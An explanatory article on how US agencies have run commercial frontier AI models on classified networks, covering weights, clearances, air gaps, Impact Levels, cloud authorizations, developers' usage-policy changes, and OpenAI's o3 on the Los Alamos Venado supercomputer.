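# Running frontier AI models on classified government computers

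## What model weights and classified networks are

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Most people use these models over the internet, and the models run on servers owned by the developer or a cloud company. Governments cannot send secret information this way, so since 2024 US agencies and their suppliers have placed commercial models on classified networks, which are approved to carry secret information and are separate from the public internet. The first models were installed in classified cloud regions, which are data centres that commercial cloud companies run for government customers at Secret or Top Secret level. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 was installed on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Most of the public evidence concerns the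 United States. Agencies redact much of it, and a good part of the rest comes from the companies that sell the models and the officials who buy them.

### Weights and inference

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, software runs enormous amounts of text through the model, measures how badly it predicts each next fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training teach it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Training occupies a large cluster of specialised chips for weeks or months. The finished weights are stored in one or more files. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

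Inference means running the finished model to get answers. Software splits the user's request into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns them into numbers. It passes those numbers through the model's layers, multiplying them by the weights, until it has a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights stay the same throughout, so a secret in a user's question does not become part of the model. The computer holds the secret in working memory while it generates the answer, and afterwards the secret remains in any logs or chat histories the operators keep. It can enter the weights only if someone trains the model further on it, and officials would then have to treat the new weights as classified too.

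Anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model without asking the developer or connecting to its systems. They can also retrain the model, and fairly light retraining can stop it from refusing requests. Other safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers, are separate programs that the holder gets only if the developer supplies them. The developer cannot recall a copy once it has left its control. Theft of the weights therefore worries both the company, which has spent heavily to make them, and a government that does not want a rival to have them.

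### Classification levels and clearances

President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines three levels of classification by the harm to national security that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. People who extract or summarise classified material must carry its markings over to the new text, so a model's summary of a Secret cable needs a Secret marking. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if combining them reveals something that meets the test for secrecy, which is relevant to language models because they are good at connecting scattered information.

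Sensitive Compartmented Information is material, mostly about intelligence sources and methods, that has its own access restrictions. A Top Secret clearance alone does not grant access to it. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* for clearance applicants lists two common conditions that the owner of such information may add: a polygraph examination and having no foreign-born relatives.

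Nuclear secrets fall under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Department of Energy's *A Classification Overview of Restricted Data (RD) and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* (2010) defines Restricted Data as information about the nuclear weapons programme, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and nuclear propulsion for ships and power for spacecraft. Documents that contain it still carry one of the three ordinary classification levels, as in "Secret Restricted Data". Only the Energy Department may decide that information belongs in this category or remove it. Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name, and covers the military use of nuclear weapons, such as stockpile numbers and targeting.

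A person needs both a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and duties that require access to see any of this material. The Department of Energy has its own L and Q clearances in addition to the usual ones. *Personnel Security* (2020), a handbook for the department's headquarters, matches clearances to material as follows.

| Clearance from the Energy Department | Ordinary national security information | Restricted Data |
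|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Confidential | None |
| Secret | Up to Secret | None |
| L | Up to Secret | Confidential only |
| Top Secret | Up to Top Secret | None |
| Q | Up to Top Secret | Up to Top Secret |

An AI company engineer with an ordinary Top Secret clearance may be able to work on an intelligence system but still lack the clearance needed for weapons design data at a nuclear laboratory.

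### The networks and the air gap

The Defense Department (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) uses an unclassified network, NIPRNet, for everyday work. NIPRNet has gateways to the internet. A separate network, SIPRNet, carries information classified up to Secret. Above it is the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, or JWICS, which is run by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The War Department's *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh* describes JWICS as a Top Secret network for compartmented information. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted the agency's chief information officer as saying it had over a million users.

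The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a part of the Energy Department, oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories and has its own networks. *Management of the National Nuclear Security Administration's Classified Enterprise Secure Network Project*, a report by the department's inspector general (Friedman, 2009), described the Enterprise Secure Network as the intended main route for sharing classified information within the agency. In June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud environment for Secret Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services, and called it the first authorized across the enterprise for such data (NNSA, 2026). The lack of such an environment until then may partly explain why OpenAI's model reached Los Alamos on a government machine.

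An air gap means that a system has no ordinary network link to the outside. Some classified systems are computers in locked rooms with no cable leading out. Others, such as SIPRNet and JWICS, are worldwide networks that send heavily encrypted traffic over long-distance lines. Their air gap is between the network and the internet.

Files enter and leave a classified network at controlled transfer points. Staff typically scan an incoming file for malicious code and compare its cryptographic fingerprint with the sender's to check that nobody has altered it. They then carry it over on a disc or drive, or pass it through a cross-domain solution, a filtering device that joins networks of different classification levels. Checks on outgoing files are stricter because a reviewer has to make sure that nothing classified leaves with them. Staff can bring in weights like any other large file, but a scan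 for malicious code cannot show how the model will behave.

Because of the gap, users get a new version of the model only when someone brings it across, often after a new security review. The model cannot search the live web. Its developer does not receive the usage data that an internet service produces, and so cannot watch for misuse or faults in the usual way.

### Impact Levels, and what "IL7" means

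The Defense Department assigns cloud services an Impact Level (IL) based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss or corruption would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which looks after the department's networks, maintains the scale, and its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four levels.

| Level | Data | Usual route for military users |
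|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and unclassified information of low sensitivity | The internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which the law or government policy requires agencies to safeguard | NIPRNet |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet |

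The numbering has gaps because DISA dropped levels 1 and 3 from an earlier six-level version of the scale, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

Classified data starts at IL6. GenAI.mil, the department's widely used AI platform, runs one level below, at IL5. DISA requires all IL6 infrastructure to be dedicated and separate from the company's other systems, and a company may offer an IL6 service only under a federal contract. The equipment and software should still be an exact or close copy of what the company sells commercially. *The Mission Owners must select and configure a cloud service offering* (2024), STIG Viewer's copy of a DISA rule, restricts IL6 data to facilities cleared for classified processing. DISA first approves the cloud service in general, and an official on the customer's side then accepts the risk of a particular use by granting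 an authorization to operate.

In May 2026 the department announced that eight companies would put AI on its "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7)" networks. The announcement, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, does not define IL7. DISA's published scale ends at IL6 in both the provider guide and its companion, DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025), and other policies cover work above Secret. DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016) records that in 2016 DISA removed a section headed "Beyond Level 6", on clouds for information above Secret, to avoid confusion and possible inaccuracy. That year's edition of the guide, DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2016), noted that the intelligence community offered approved clouds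 above Secret, and it referred readers to the department's own cloud team for details.

Journalists have explained IL7 in slightly different ways. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes it as the level for Top Secret and other highly sensitive national security information, while Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) uses the phrase "highly restricted data". IL7 is most likely shorthand for Top Secret clouds, probably including compartmented ones. If so, an outsider can tell from the label roughly how secret the data is. Unlike IL6, however, IL7 does not refer to any public list of security requirements.

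### Three ways to run a model

A government that wants to use a frontier model on a classified network can buy a service that a company runs in a classified cloud region. It can also have the developer's weights installed on a government-owned machine, as at Los Alamos, or download publicly released weights and run them itself. The table shows the usual arrangement in each case, though a contract can change it.

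| | Company service in a classified cloud region | Developer's weights on a government-owned machine | Openly downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the file? | The cloud company, in its data centre; the developer keeps the original | The agency or laboratory, under licence; the developer keeps the original | The government and anyone else who downloads it |
| Who can update the model? | The developer and cloud company, within the government's approval rules | The developer supplies a new file and the government decides whether to install it | The government, which can install a newer release or retrain the one it has |
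| Who sees the logs? | The government, and cleared company staff as far as contract and encryption allow | The government, and cleared company staff if it lets them in | The government |
| Who can switch it off? | The company or the government | The government; the developer can end the licence but has no remote switch | The government |

The company-run service is the hardest of these to define because it often involves two companies. The developer makes the model, and a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft operates the servers. The developer may have no direct access to those servers, in which case it would have to ask the cloud provider to install an update or stop the service. DISA has rules for dividing the work between provider and customer, but it wrote them for cloud services in general, not for AI models. For a finished application, the provider secures everything from the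 physical network up to the software, and the customer looks after its data, its users' identities and the settings it controls. Administrators at IL4 and above must be US citizens, US nationals or other "U.S. persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents.

Logs are stored data, and DISA wants military customers to encrypt stored data with keys that only the customers control, so that the provider's staff cannot easily read it and the customer can make it unreadable by destroying the keys. If a cloud application does not allow this, an official has to accept the risk. Encrypting stored files does not protect a request during ordinary inference, which needs the request in readable form in the server's memory. The server's administrators therefore have to be trusted, however the logs are handled.

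When a model runs on a government-owned machine, the developer's means of controlling its use are mostly legal. The developer can sue or refuse to supply the next version. It could also insist on technical locks, such as encrypting the weights so that they load only with a key it holds, but an air gap makes such a key hard to manage from outside. With open weights, even the licence gives the developer little practical control, because it cannot see what the government does with the model. The government has more freedom in that case, but it must find the hardware, test the model and build any safeguards it wants itself.

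Suppose an intelligence analyst wants a company-run model at IL6 to summarize a Secret report. She logs in at a SIPRNet terminal with a smart card and pastes the report into a chat window. The request travels over SIPRNet and through a cloud access point, a guarded junction where the department can monitor traffic, into the company's dedicated data centre. The service there checks that she has permission to use it and may screen the text with a classifier. A server with the weights already loaded performs inference, and the answer returns by the same route. The system records the exchange, ideally encrypted with the government's keys. Cleared operators at the cloud company can see whether the service is working and how busy it is, but whether they or the developer can read the exchange depends on the contract and the design. The analyst checks the summary and marks it Secret.

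At a nuclear laboratory with its own computer for running the model, a weapons scientist with a Q clearance would log in to the laboratory's classified network and send a question about Secret Restricted Data. The question would go to that computer, which laboratory staff administer. Inference works the same way as in the cloud. The weights, question, answer and log all stay on government equipment, and the developer learns of the exchange only if the laboratory shows it to a company employee with a Q clearance and a need to see it.

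## The first models in classified clouds, 2023 to 2024

Commercial language models reached classified networks through cloud companies that already worked there. Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 into its Top Secret cloud in May 2024. In November, Amazon and Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to armies and spy agencies, began offering Anthropic's Claude to US defence and intelligence users. Google won approval for an air-gapped cloud in April 2024 but didn't add its Gemini models until 2025. Most of the detail comes from the companies' announcements, and outsiders cannot check how well the models performed on secret material.

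### GPT-4 in the Top Secret cloud

In 2023 the CIA launched a chatbot similar to ChatGPT for unclassified work, and the intelligence agencies wanted one for classified work too. Microsoft, which has invested heavily in OpenAI and resells its models through the Azure cloud, had started working on this in 2022. The work took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa, according to *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024). The service went live on 2 May 2024 on a network that only the US government can reach. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said that about 10,000 people could in theory use it.

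Chappell also said that no major language model had run fully disconnected from the internet before, though that depends on what counts as major. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, and anyone with the hardware could run them on a disconnected computer. He described GPT-4 as "static", meaning that it could read files but not learn from them, so it would not retain secrets from them. This is true of any model during inference. The isolation mattered because it kept conversations on a government network, away from systems where a company might collect them for later training.

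The model was answering questions in May, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit the service. Chappell told DefenseScoop at the time that it was a Defense Department trial, while Manson described intelligence agencies as the customer. Both may be right, since the Top Secret cloud serves the department and the agencies. Wider use was not possible until 16 January 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use*. By then the service offered GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4.

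DISA cleared Azure OpenAI Service for unclassified work at IL4 and IL5 in September 2024 and for Secret data, at IL6, in early February 2025 (Phillips, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*). The Secret approval came after the one for Top Secret. Microsoft has since replaced these models with newer ones, and in January 2026 it brought GPT-5.2 to both its Secret and Top Secret clouds.

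### Claude through Amazon and Palantir

Anthropic took its first step in June 2024, when it announced that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were available in the marketplace that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs for US intelligence agencies. Both models were also available in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for unclassified government work.

On 7 November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced the better-known arrangement, which would let defence and intelligence agencies use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform, software that connects language models to a customer's own data. Anthropic supplied the models, and Amazon supplied the servers and SageMaker, its service for hosting models. Palantir supplied the program that officials would use and the environment it ran in. DISA had accredited that environment at IL6, so the arrangement covered data up to Secret.

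The companies said that Claude would process large amounts of data quickly, find patterns, speed up document review and help officials make their own decisions under time pressure. They gave no results from classified work. Palantir's chief technology officer instead cited an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. This is a seller's account of a commercial job, and it is little evidence of how Claude would handle tasks such as reading contradictory intelligence reports. He also called Palantir the first industry partner to bring Claude into classified environments.

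Claude became available at Top Secret two months later. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* announced that Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, had authority to operate in the Top Secret cloud. Customers there could query the model and set filters on its answers, but they did not yet have the ready-made tools that Bedrock's commercial users had for searching their own documents and for building agents, programs in which a model carries out several steps by itself.

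In June 2025 Anthropic followed these standard models with Claude Gov, a family built for national security customers. The company later had a dispute with the Defense Department over limits on the use of Claude Gov.

### Google's air-gapped cloud

Microsoft and Amazon run their classified regions in their own data centres. Google Distributed Cloud can instead be installed in the customer's building, where it runs Google's cloud software without any connection to Google. This is closer to a government-run machine, although Google supplies the software and the list of approved hardware.

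Palmer announced in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* (April 2024) that intelligence agencies could use Google's cloud product for Secret and Top Secret work, and that the Defense Department could use it for Top Secret work. She listed AI tools for translation, transcribing speech and reading text in images, along with software for building custom models, but not Gemini. SiliconANGLE's *Google looks to spearhead AI adoption in the public sector* (2024) reported that in October Google promised Gemini for Secret and Top Secret workloads "early next year".

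Gemini took longer to reach air-gapped systems. In April 2025 Google Cloud was planning a preview for the third quarter. DISA granted IL6 authorization in May, according to Palmer (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that Google put Gemini on general sale for air-gapped systems on 27 August. Customers could then order it, but this does not show that any agency was running Gemini on a classified network that summer. Gemini has replaced the translation and speech tools as the product's main AI offering.

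### Moving a model across the gap

Google's published instructions for installing its air-gapped cloud show roughly what the work involves. They cover the cloud software as a whole, but extra rules may apply to transferring a particular model's weights. Microsoft and Amazon do not describe their procedures in their announcements.

The first step is to install the hardware. Google surveys the site for space, power and cooling, and a manufacturer then ships assembled racks, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. A language model also needs AI chips with enough memory to hold its weights. DISA requires separate equipment at IL6, so a company cannot shift secret work to spare machines in its commercial cloud when demand rises. It has to buy and install enough chips for the classified region in advance.

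Staff then download the software on a computer with internet access, copy it to a portable drive and carry the drive to the isolated site. A model's weights would be among the largest files in the package. Before installing anything, staff check each file's cryptographic fingerprint, or checksum. Google accepts two methods, SHA-256 and the older MD5. MD5 detects a damaged copy but is a poor defence against a skilled forger. For a related product, Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud for VMware downloads* instructs customers to check a digital signature as well, which confirms that the package came from Google.

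On the isolated side, staff upload the files to a private registry, a local store from which the servers get software instead of the internet. Google Cloud keeps operating systems, firmware and packaged applications there, and an engineer must file a ticket for access before changing them. For a language model, staff would then load the weights onto the AI chips, connect the service to the network's login and logging systems, and check that it responds to requests.

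An official must then grant the authorization to operate before people can use the service for real work. When the developer releases a better version, staff download, check, carry and install it in the same way, and security officials review the change. How long that review takes depends largely on what the original authorization covered.

### What an authorization examines

DISA's general approval of a cloud service is called a provisional authorization. Each part of the Defense Department is then responsible for authorizing its own use, as wesand (2024) explained in a Microsoft blog post, *Azure OpenAI now authorized as a service at DoD IL4 and IL5*. Intelligence agencies follow their own rule, Intelligence Community Directive 503. AWS cites both IL6 and the directive as the basis for its Secret cloud.

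The assessors work through a long list of security controls, most from a catalogue that the US standards agency NIST wrote for government computer systems in general. They check who can log in and with what privileges, whether the system records what users and administrators do, how it encrypts data, how staff install changes, and what happens after a break-in. The company documents each control, and the assessors test a selection before the official decides.

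None of this measures whether a model's answers are true. An official could properly authorize a service whose model invents a source in one answer out of twenty, as long as only cleared users can see the answer and the system logs it. The catalogue also doesn't include a test of whether a model could help someone design a pathogen or break into a network. Agencies can test for these things separately, but an authorization to operate is not evidence that they have.

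Some approvals cover many cloud services at once. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) lists the OpenAI service among 26 products, including databases and login software, that officials cleared for Top Secret work at the same time. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed in April 2026, lists in a table the services and features covered by the IL6 authorization, such as search, backup and billing.

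Amazon's approvals for unclassified work go further by naming exact models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) covers "Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1", Claude 3 Haiku and two Llama models. FedRAMP is the government-wide programme for approving unclassified cloud services. Officials can see from such a list which version they are getting, but the list does not guarantee how that version behaves. It can also go out of date quickly. Amazon announced the approval on 23 May 2025, one day after Anthropic released Claude 4.

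### How long it takes

AWS said that the rules for classified work often delay a new product by 18 to 24 months. It did not explain how it calculated this figure, and it had a reason to choose a large one because it was advertising a programme to shorten the wait. The company also said that its partners had cut the time AI companies need to prepare for classified approval from over a year to a few months.

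Microsoft's record is more reliable because it includes dates. The company spent about 18 months building the isolated service, which was authorized for Top Secret work more than eight months after it went live. The table compares when several models were released publicly with when they became available in a classified cloud.

| Model | Public release | Arrival in a classified cloud | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
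| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024, Top Secret, for testing only | Nearly 14 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2025, Top Secret | 8 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version | October 2024 | January 2025, Top Secret | Just under 3 months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | January 2026, Secret and Top Secret | 5 weeks |

Much of the early delay came from doing the job for the first time. Once officials have authorized a service, the company can add a new model without seeking approval again for the login system, logs and encryption. This probably explains most of the reduction in delay. Customers also pressed for speed, and Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026) credits them with an "accelerated release timeline". GPT-5.2 went on sale to ordinary Azure customers on 11 December 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), and the classified release followed on 15 January.

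Five weeks is the shortest delay on the public record, and it should not be taken as typical. GPT-5.6 reached Azure's commercial customers on 9 July 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) shows that the model took two months to reach even the unclassified government cloud. The date a company announces that a model is available is also only the earliest date anyone could use it. An agency may still have to approve its own use, and its programmers may have to adjust software they built around how the old model behaved.

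For these reasons, people on classified networks usually work with older models than the public does. When officials cleared GPT-4o for Top Secret work in January 2025, OpenAI had been selling o1, a stronger model for reasoning, for over a month. More secret systems sometimes get newer models than less secret ones. Analysts in Amazon's Top Secret cloud had the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four months before Amazon announced the IL5 approval of the original version.

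### The policy changes of 2024

Both developers also had to change their own rules. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then removed the second phrase without announcing it, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported. The new policy still prohibited harming people and developing or using weapons. A spokesman said the company wanted clearer rules and to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA.

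Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written about these risks with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the new wording put legal compliance ahead of safety, since much military activity is lawful. She expected the models' errors and biases to make military operations less precise and harm more civilians. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, objected that a ban on weapons alone still allows support for the command systems that weapons are useless without. Her point applies to classified clouds, where a model that summarizes reports for a military headquarters may affect where weapons strike even though it doesn't develop them.

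Microsoft began building its isolated service more than a year before OpenAI dropped the ban. It is unclear whether the ban's wording would have covered the service, because much of the intelligence agencies' work is not military.

In October 2024 OpenAI (2024) described a formal internal review for national security projects, led by its product policy and national security teams. The reviewers were to judge each proposed use against the company's usage policy and the broad values of democracy, safety, responsibility and accountability. OpenAI did not publish the reviewers' decisions. It has since replaced this framework with National Security Principles, which it announced in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026).

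Anthropic kept its general prohibitions but allowed exceptions by contract. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had banned the design and use of weapons, covert tracking and "battlefield management applications". The only special provisions for governments covered some office work and missing-persons searches by the police. The *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June, added a clause allowing the company to agree on different restrictions with selected government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

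Later that month Anthropic explained that it was using the clause to let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, for instance to combat human trafficking, uncover covert influence campaigns or warn of military action. The bans on weapons work, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 on Anthropic's own scale of danger, and all the models it had released by then were at that level. The clause is still in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, but there has been pressure to widen the exceptions. By October 2025 the company was planning to let customers such as the Defense Department conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov under human supervision, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

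Anyone can read OpenAI's general rules, but they are so broad that much depends on private decisions about what counts as harm. Anthropic's general rules are more specific, but an agency's contract may override them, and the public knows only what Anthropic has chosen to say about those exceptions.

Enforcement is harder for both. Anthropic's 2024 policy relied on staff who would monitor use and could suspend offenders. In the Top Secret clouds, Microsoft says OpenAI has no access to prompts or answers, and Amazon says Bedrock does not keep customers' queries or share them with model developers. Agencies need that secrecy, but it means a developer would probably learn of a breach of its policy only if the agency, or a contractor with access such as Palantir, reported it.

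## OpenAI's o3 on the Venado supercomputer, 2025

In 2025 OpenAI gave Los Alamos National Laboratory a copy of the weights of o3 to run on the laboratory's own supercomputer, Venado, rather than in a company-run cloud. o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in long intermediate text before it answers. Most of what is known about the installation comes from OpenAI, the laboratory and the agency that oversees it, NNSA. A reporter who visited for Vox also described how the weights arrived.

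### The agreement of January 2025

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory had worked together before. In July 2024 the laboratory announced an experiment to test whether GPT-4o could help people carry out and troubleshoot standard biology lab procedures. In later work with OpenAI, participants used *E. coli* bacteria to make and purify insulin. The laboratory concluded that AI can raise novices' skill at complex experiments, whether or not they mean well. It had also tested the reasoning of o1, the first model in OpenAI's o-series.

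OpenAI announced the new partnership on 30 January 2025 at a meeting in Washington with members of Congress and representatives of the new Trump administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft to put "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. Researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. OpenAI did not explain what Microsoft would do on Venado, which neither company had built, and Los Alamos did not mention Microsoft in its own announcements.

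OpenAI and Los Alamos also described the purpose of their partnership differently. OpenAI listed mostly civilian goals, such as treating disease, protecting the power grid and understanding the forces of nature, and then added the laboratories' work on nuclear security. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) gave similar examples but said at the start that the models were for national security research. It also said that Venado would move to a classified network, which OpenAI did not mention.

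### The delivery and the move to a classified network

OpenAI brought the o3 weights to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard, according to Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, does not say who employed the guards or whether OpenAI had encrypted the files. He discloses that Vox Media has a partnership agreement with OpenAI and says that its reporting is independent.

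He describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, which would explain why someone had to carry the weights in. The briefcases and guards were probably used more to prevent theft than because of the size of the load. Even a very large model fits on one small drive, so the use of more than one briefcase is weak evidence of o3's size.

Accounts of when Venado joined the classified network differ. The most useful evidence dates from May 2025, when Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a series about the machine's first year. The laboratory on 1 May and its *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) on 15 May both described the move as under way. A laboratory newsletter still described the move as upcoming on 11 June, but only because it reprinted the January announcement. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) and NNSA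 (2025) both reported that the move was complete. The trade site ExecutiveGov then dated it to early 2025, probably paraphrasing them loosely.

| Source | Published | Wording about the move |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, first announcement | 30 January 2025 | "will be moved" |
| Los Alamos, series on Venado | 1 and 15 May 2025 | "as it moves to a classified network" |
| Los Alamos, newsletter | 11 June 2025 | "will be moved" (reprinted text) |
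| Los Alamos and NNSA | 28 August 2025 | "earlier this year" |
| ExecutiveGov | August 2025 | "early in 2025" |
| Vox | 2 April 2026 | "in August" |

The May articles and Vox's date can both be right if the laboratory began the move in the spring and opened the machine for secret work in August. Keating writes that "the system" initially served many kinds of scientific research. He may mean o3, in which case the model spent its first weeks at Los Alamos on unclassified problems, or he may mean Venado itself, which had been doing such work since 2024.

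OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025. The weights reached Los Alamos within seven weeks, and the laboratory announced their use on a classified network just over four months after the public release. That was quicker than the eight months GPT-4o had taken to reach the classified clouds. By then, o3 was no longer OpenAI's newest reasoning model, because the company had released GPT-5 on 7 August.

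### The machine and the memory a model needs

When Venado opened at Los Alamos in April 2024, The Next Platform, a publication about high-end computing, described it as an experimental system for research on hardware and software. Most of the laboratory's supercomputers are used for nuclear stockpile work from the start, and they have few graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing there, explained that a weapons simulation can occupy half a machine for six months, and that it fetches data from memory so irregularly that a GPU does little better than an ordinary processor. A language model mostly multiplies large, regular blocks of numbers, which GPUs excel at. Venado had thousands of GPUs, so it suited o3 better than the laboratory's usual machines would have.

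Los Alamos National Laboratory lists 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips and 920 Nvidia Grace CPU superchips in Venado. A Grace Hopper superchip joins an ordinary processor, or CPU, to a GPU. A Grace CPU superchip joins two CPUs and has no GPU, so it is more useful for conventional simulations than for a language model.

Venado came 11th in the June 2024 edition of TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and 19th a year later. Its score was 98.5 petaflops, or 98.5 million billion calculations a second. Keating gives a figure of 10 exaflops, about a hundred times higher. The figures differ mainly because the ranking uses the precise 64-bit numbers that physicists need, while a language model can run on 8-bit numbers, which GPUs process much faster.

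Memory matters as much as speed for running a large model. TOP500 lists Venado's hardware as the Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) EX254n, and HPE specifies 96 gigabytes of fast memory for each GPU in that unit. Venado has 2,560 GPUs, arranged in 640 nodes of four, which gives it about 246 terabytes of this memory in total.

OpenAI has not published o3's size, so this example uses a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. Each superchip holds 96 gigabytes, so one copy needs 11 superchips, and 2,560 superchips could hold 232 copies. Engineers would find it simpler to give each copy whole nodes. Three nodes have 1,152 gigabytes, which leaves 152 gigabytes to spare, and the machine could hold 213 copies this way. Storing each parameter more precisely, at two bytes, would roughly halve the number of copies.

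| One trillion parameters | One byte each | Two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 1,000 GB | 2,000 GB |
| Superchips needed | 11 | 21 |
| Copies the machine could hold | 232 | 121 |
| Whole nodes needed | 3 | 6 |
| Copies, using whole nodes | 213 | 106 |

A working service would have room for fewer copies because each open conversation needs its own memory. The model stores intermediate results for every token it reads or writes so that it does not have to compute them again. A reasoning model fills this memory quickly because it also stores results for the text it writes while reasoning. Giving each one-byte copy a fourth node would raise its spare memory from 152 to 536 gigabytes and reduce the number of copies to 160.

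Memory speed limits how quickly an answer appears. The Next Platform put the combined speed of Venado's GPU memory at 9.75 petabytes a second, or about 3.8 terabytes a second per GPU. At that speed, twelve GPUs could read the 1,000 gigabytes of weights about 46 times a second. If the model used all its weights for every token and produced one token per reading, a user would get at most about 46 tokens a second. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which makes them faster, and the GPUs can work on many users' answers during the same reading.

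On these rough figures, twenty copies of a model this large, each running on three nodes, would take up less than a tenth of Venado. The laboratory has not said how much of the machine it uses for o3 and how much for simulations.

### What the scientists use it for

In August 2025 the laboratory said that Venado would be used to study how plutonium ages, to make sure there are effective guardrails against biological threats, and for other national security research. Radioactive decay slowly damages plutonium, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, so scientists must use other means to determine whether the old cores of its warheads are still sound. The announcement covers the whole machine and does not distinguish o3's role in this work from that of conventional simulations.

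Keating reports that the laboratory moved Venado to the secure network so that staff could use it for weapons research, and that the chatbot now has access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear data. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told him that AI tools might help design an explosive that does not go off when dropped, or weapon parts that are cheaper, easier and safer to make. Lang did not say that o3 had produced any such design.

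The laboratory has not said what kind of access to secret data it allows the model. A scientist might paste a secret report into the chat window, or programmers might connect the model to a database that it can search by itself. Some of the laboratory's most sensitive nuclear data is kept on magnetic tapes, off any accessible network, so a model on the classified network would not automatically have access to all of the laboratory's data.

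Keating also writes that the records of more than 1,000 US nuclear tests are now training data for AI, but this does not show that anyone has trained o3 on them. *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, a factsheet from Los Alamos National Laboratory's government affairs office, lists using weapons test data to build "frontier-class AI models" as something that more investment would make possible. If the laboratory did retrain o3 on such records, OpenAI would need people with the right clearances even to look at the resulting model.

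Grider told Keating that scientists can give a simulated weapon a "disease" and then blow it up in a thousand different ways. Weapons laboratories have used physics programs to do this for decades. A language model could help write the code, choose which cases to run or summarize the results. Grider, who has spent his career programming, hopes AI will take over writing code altogether.

Staff at the three laboratories use o3 from their desktop computers, typing questions much as they would to the public ChatGPT. Officials did not let Keating question the model himself. Grider said that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he was surprised how fast people became dependent on the model, but he gave no number of users. The laboratory said in August that it and its sister institutions were using OpenAI models for "hundreds of applications", but it had used the same phrase in January,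 before o3 arrived, so the phrase does not indicate how much o3 is used on Venado.

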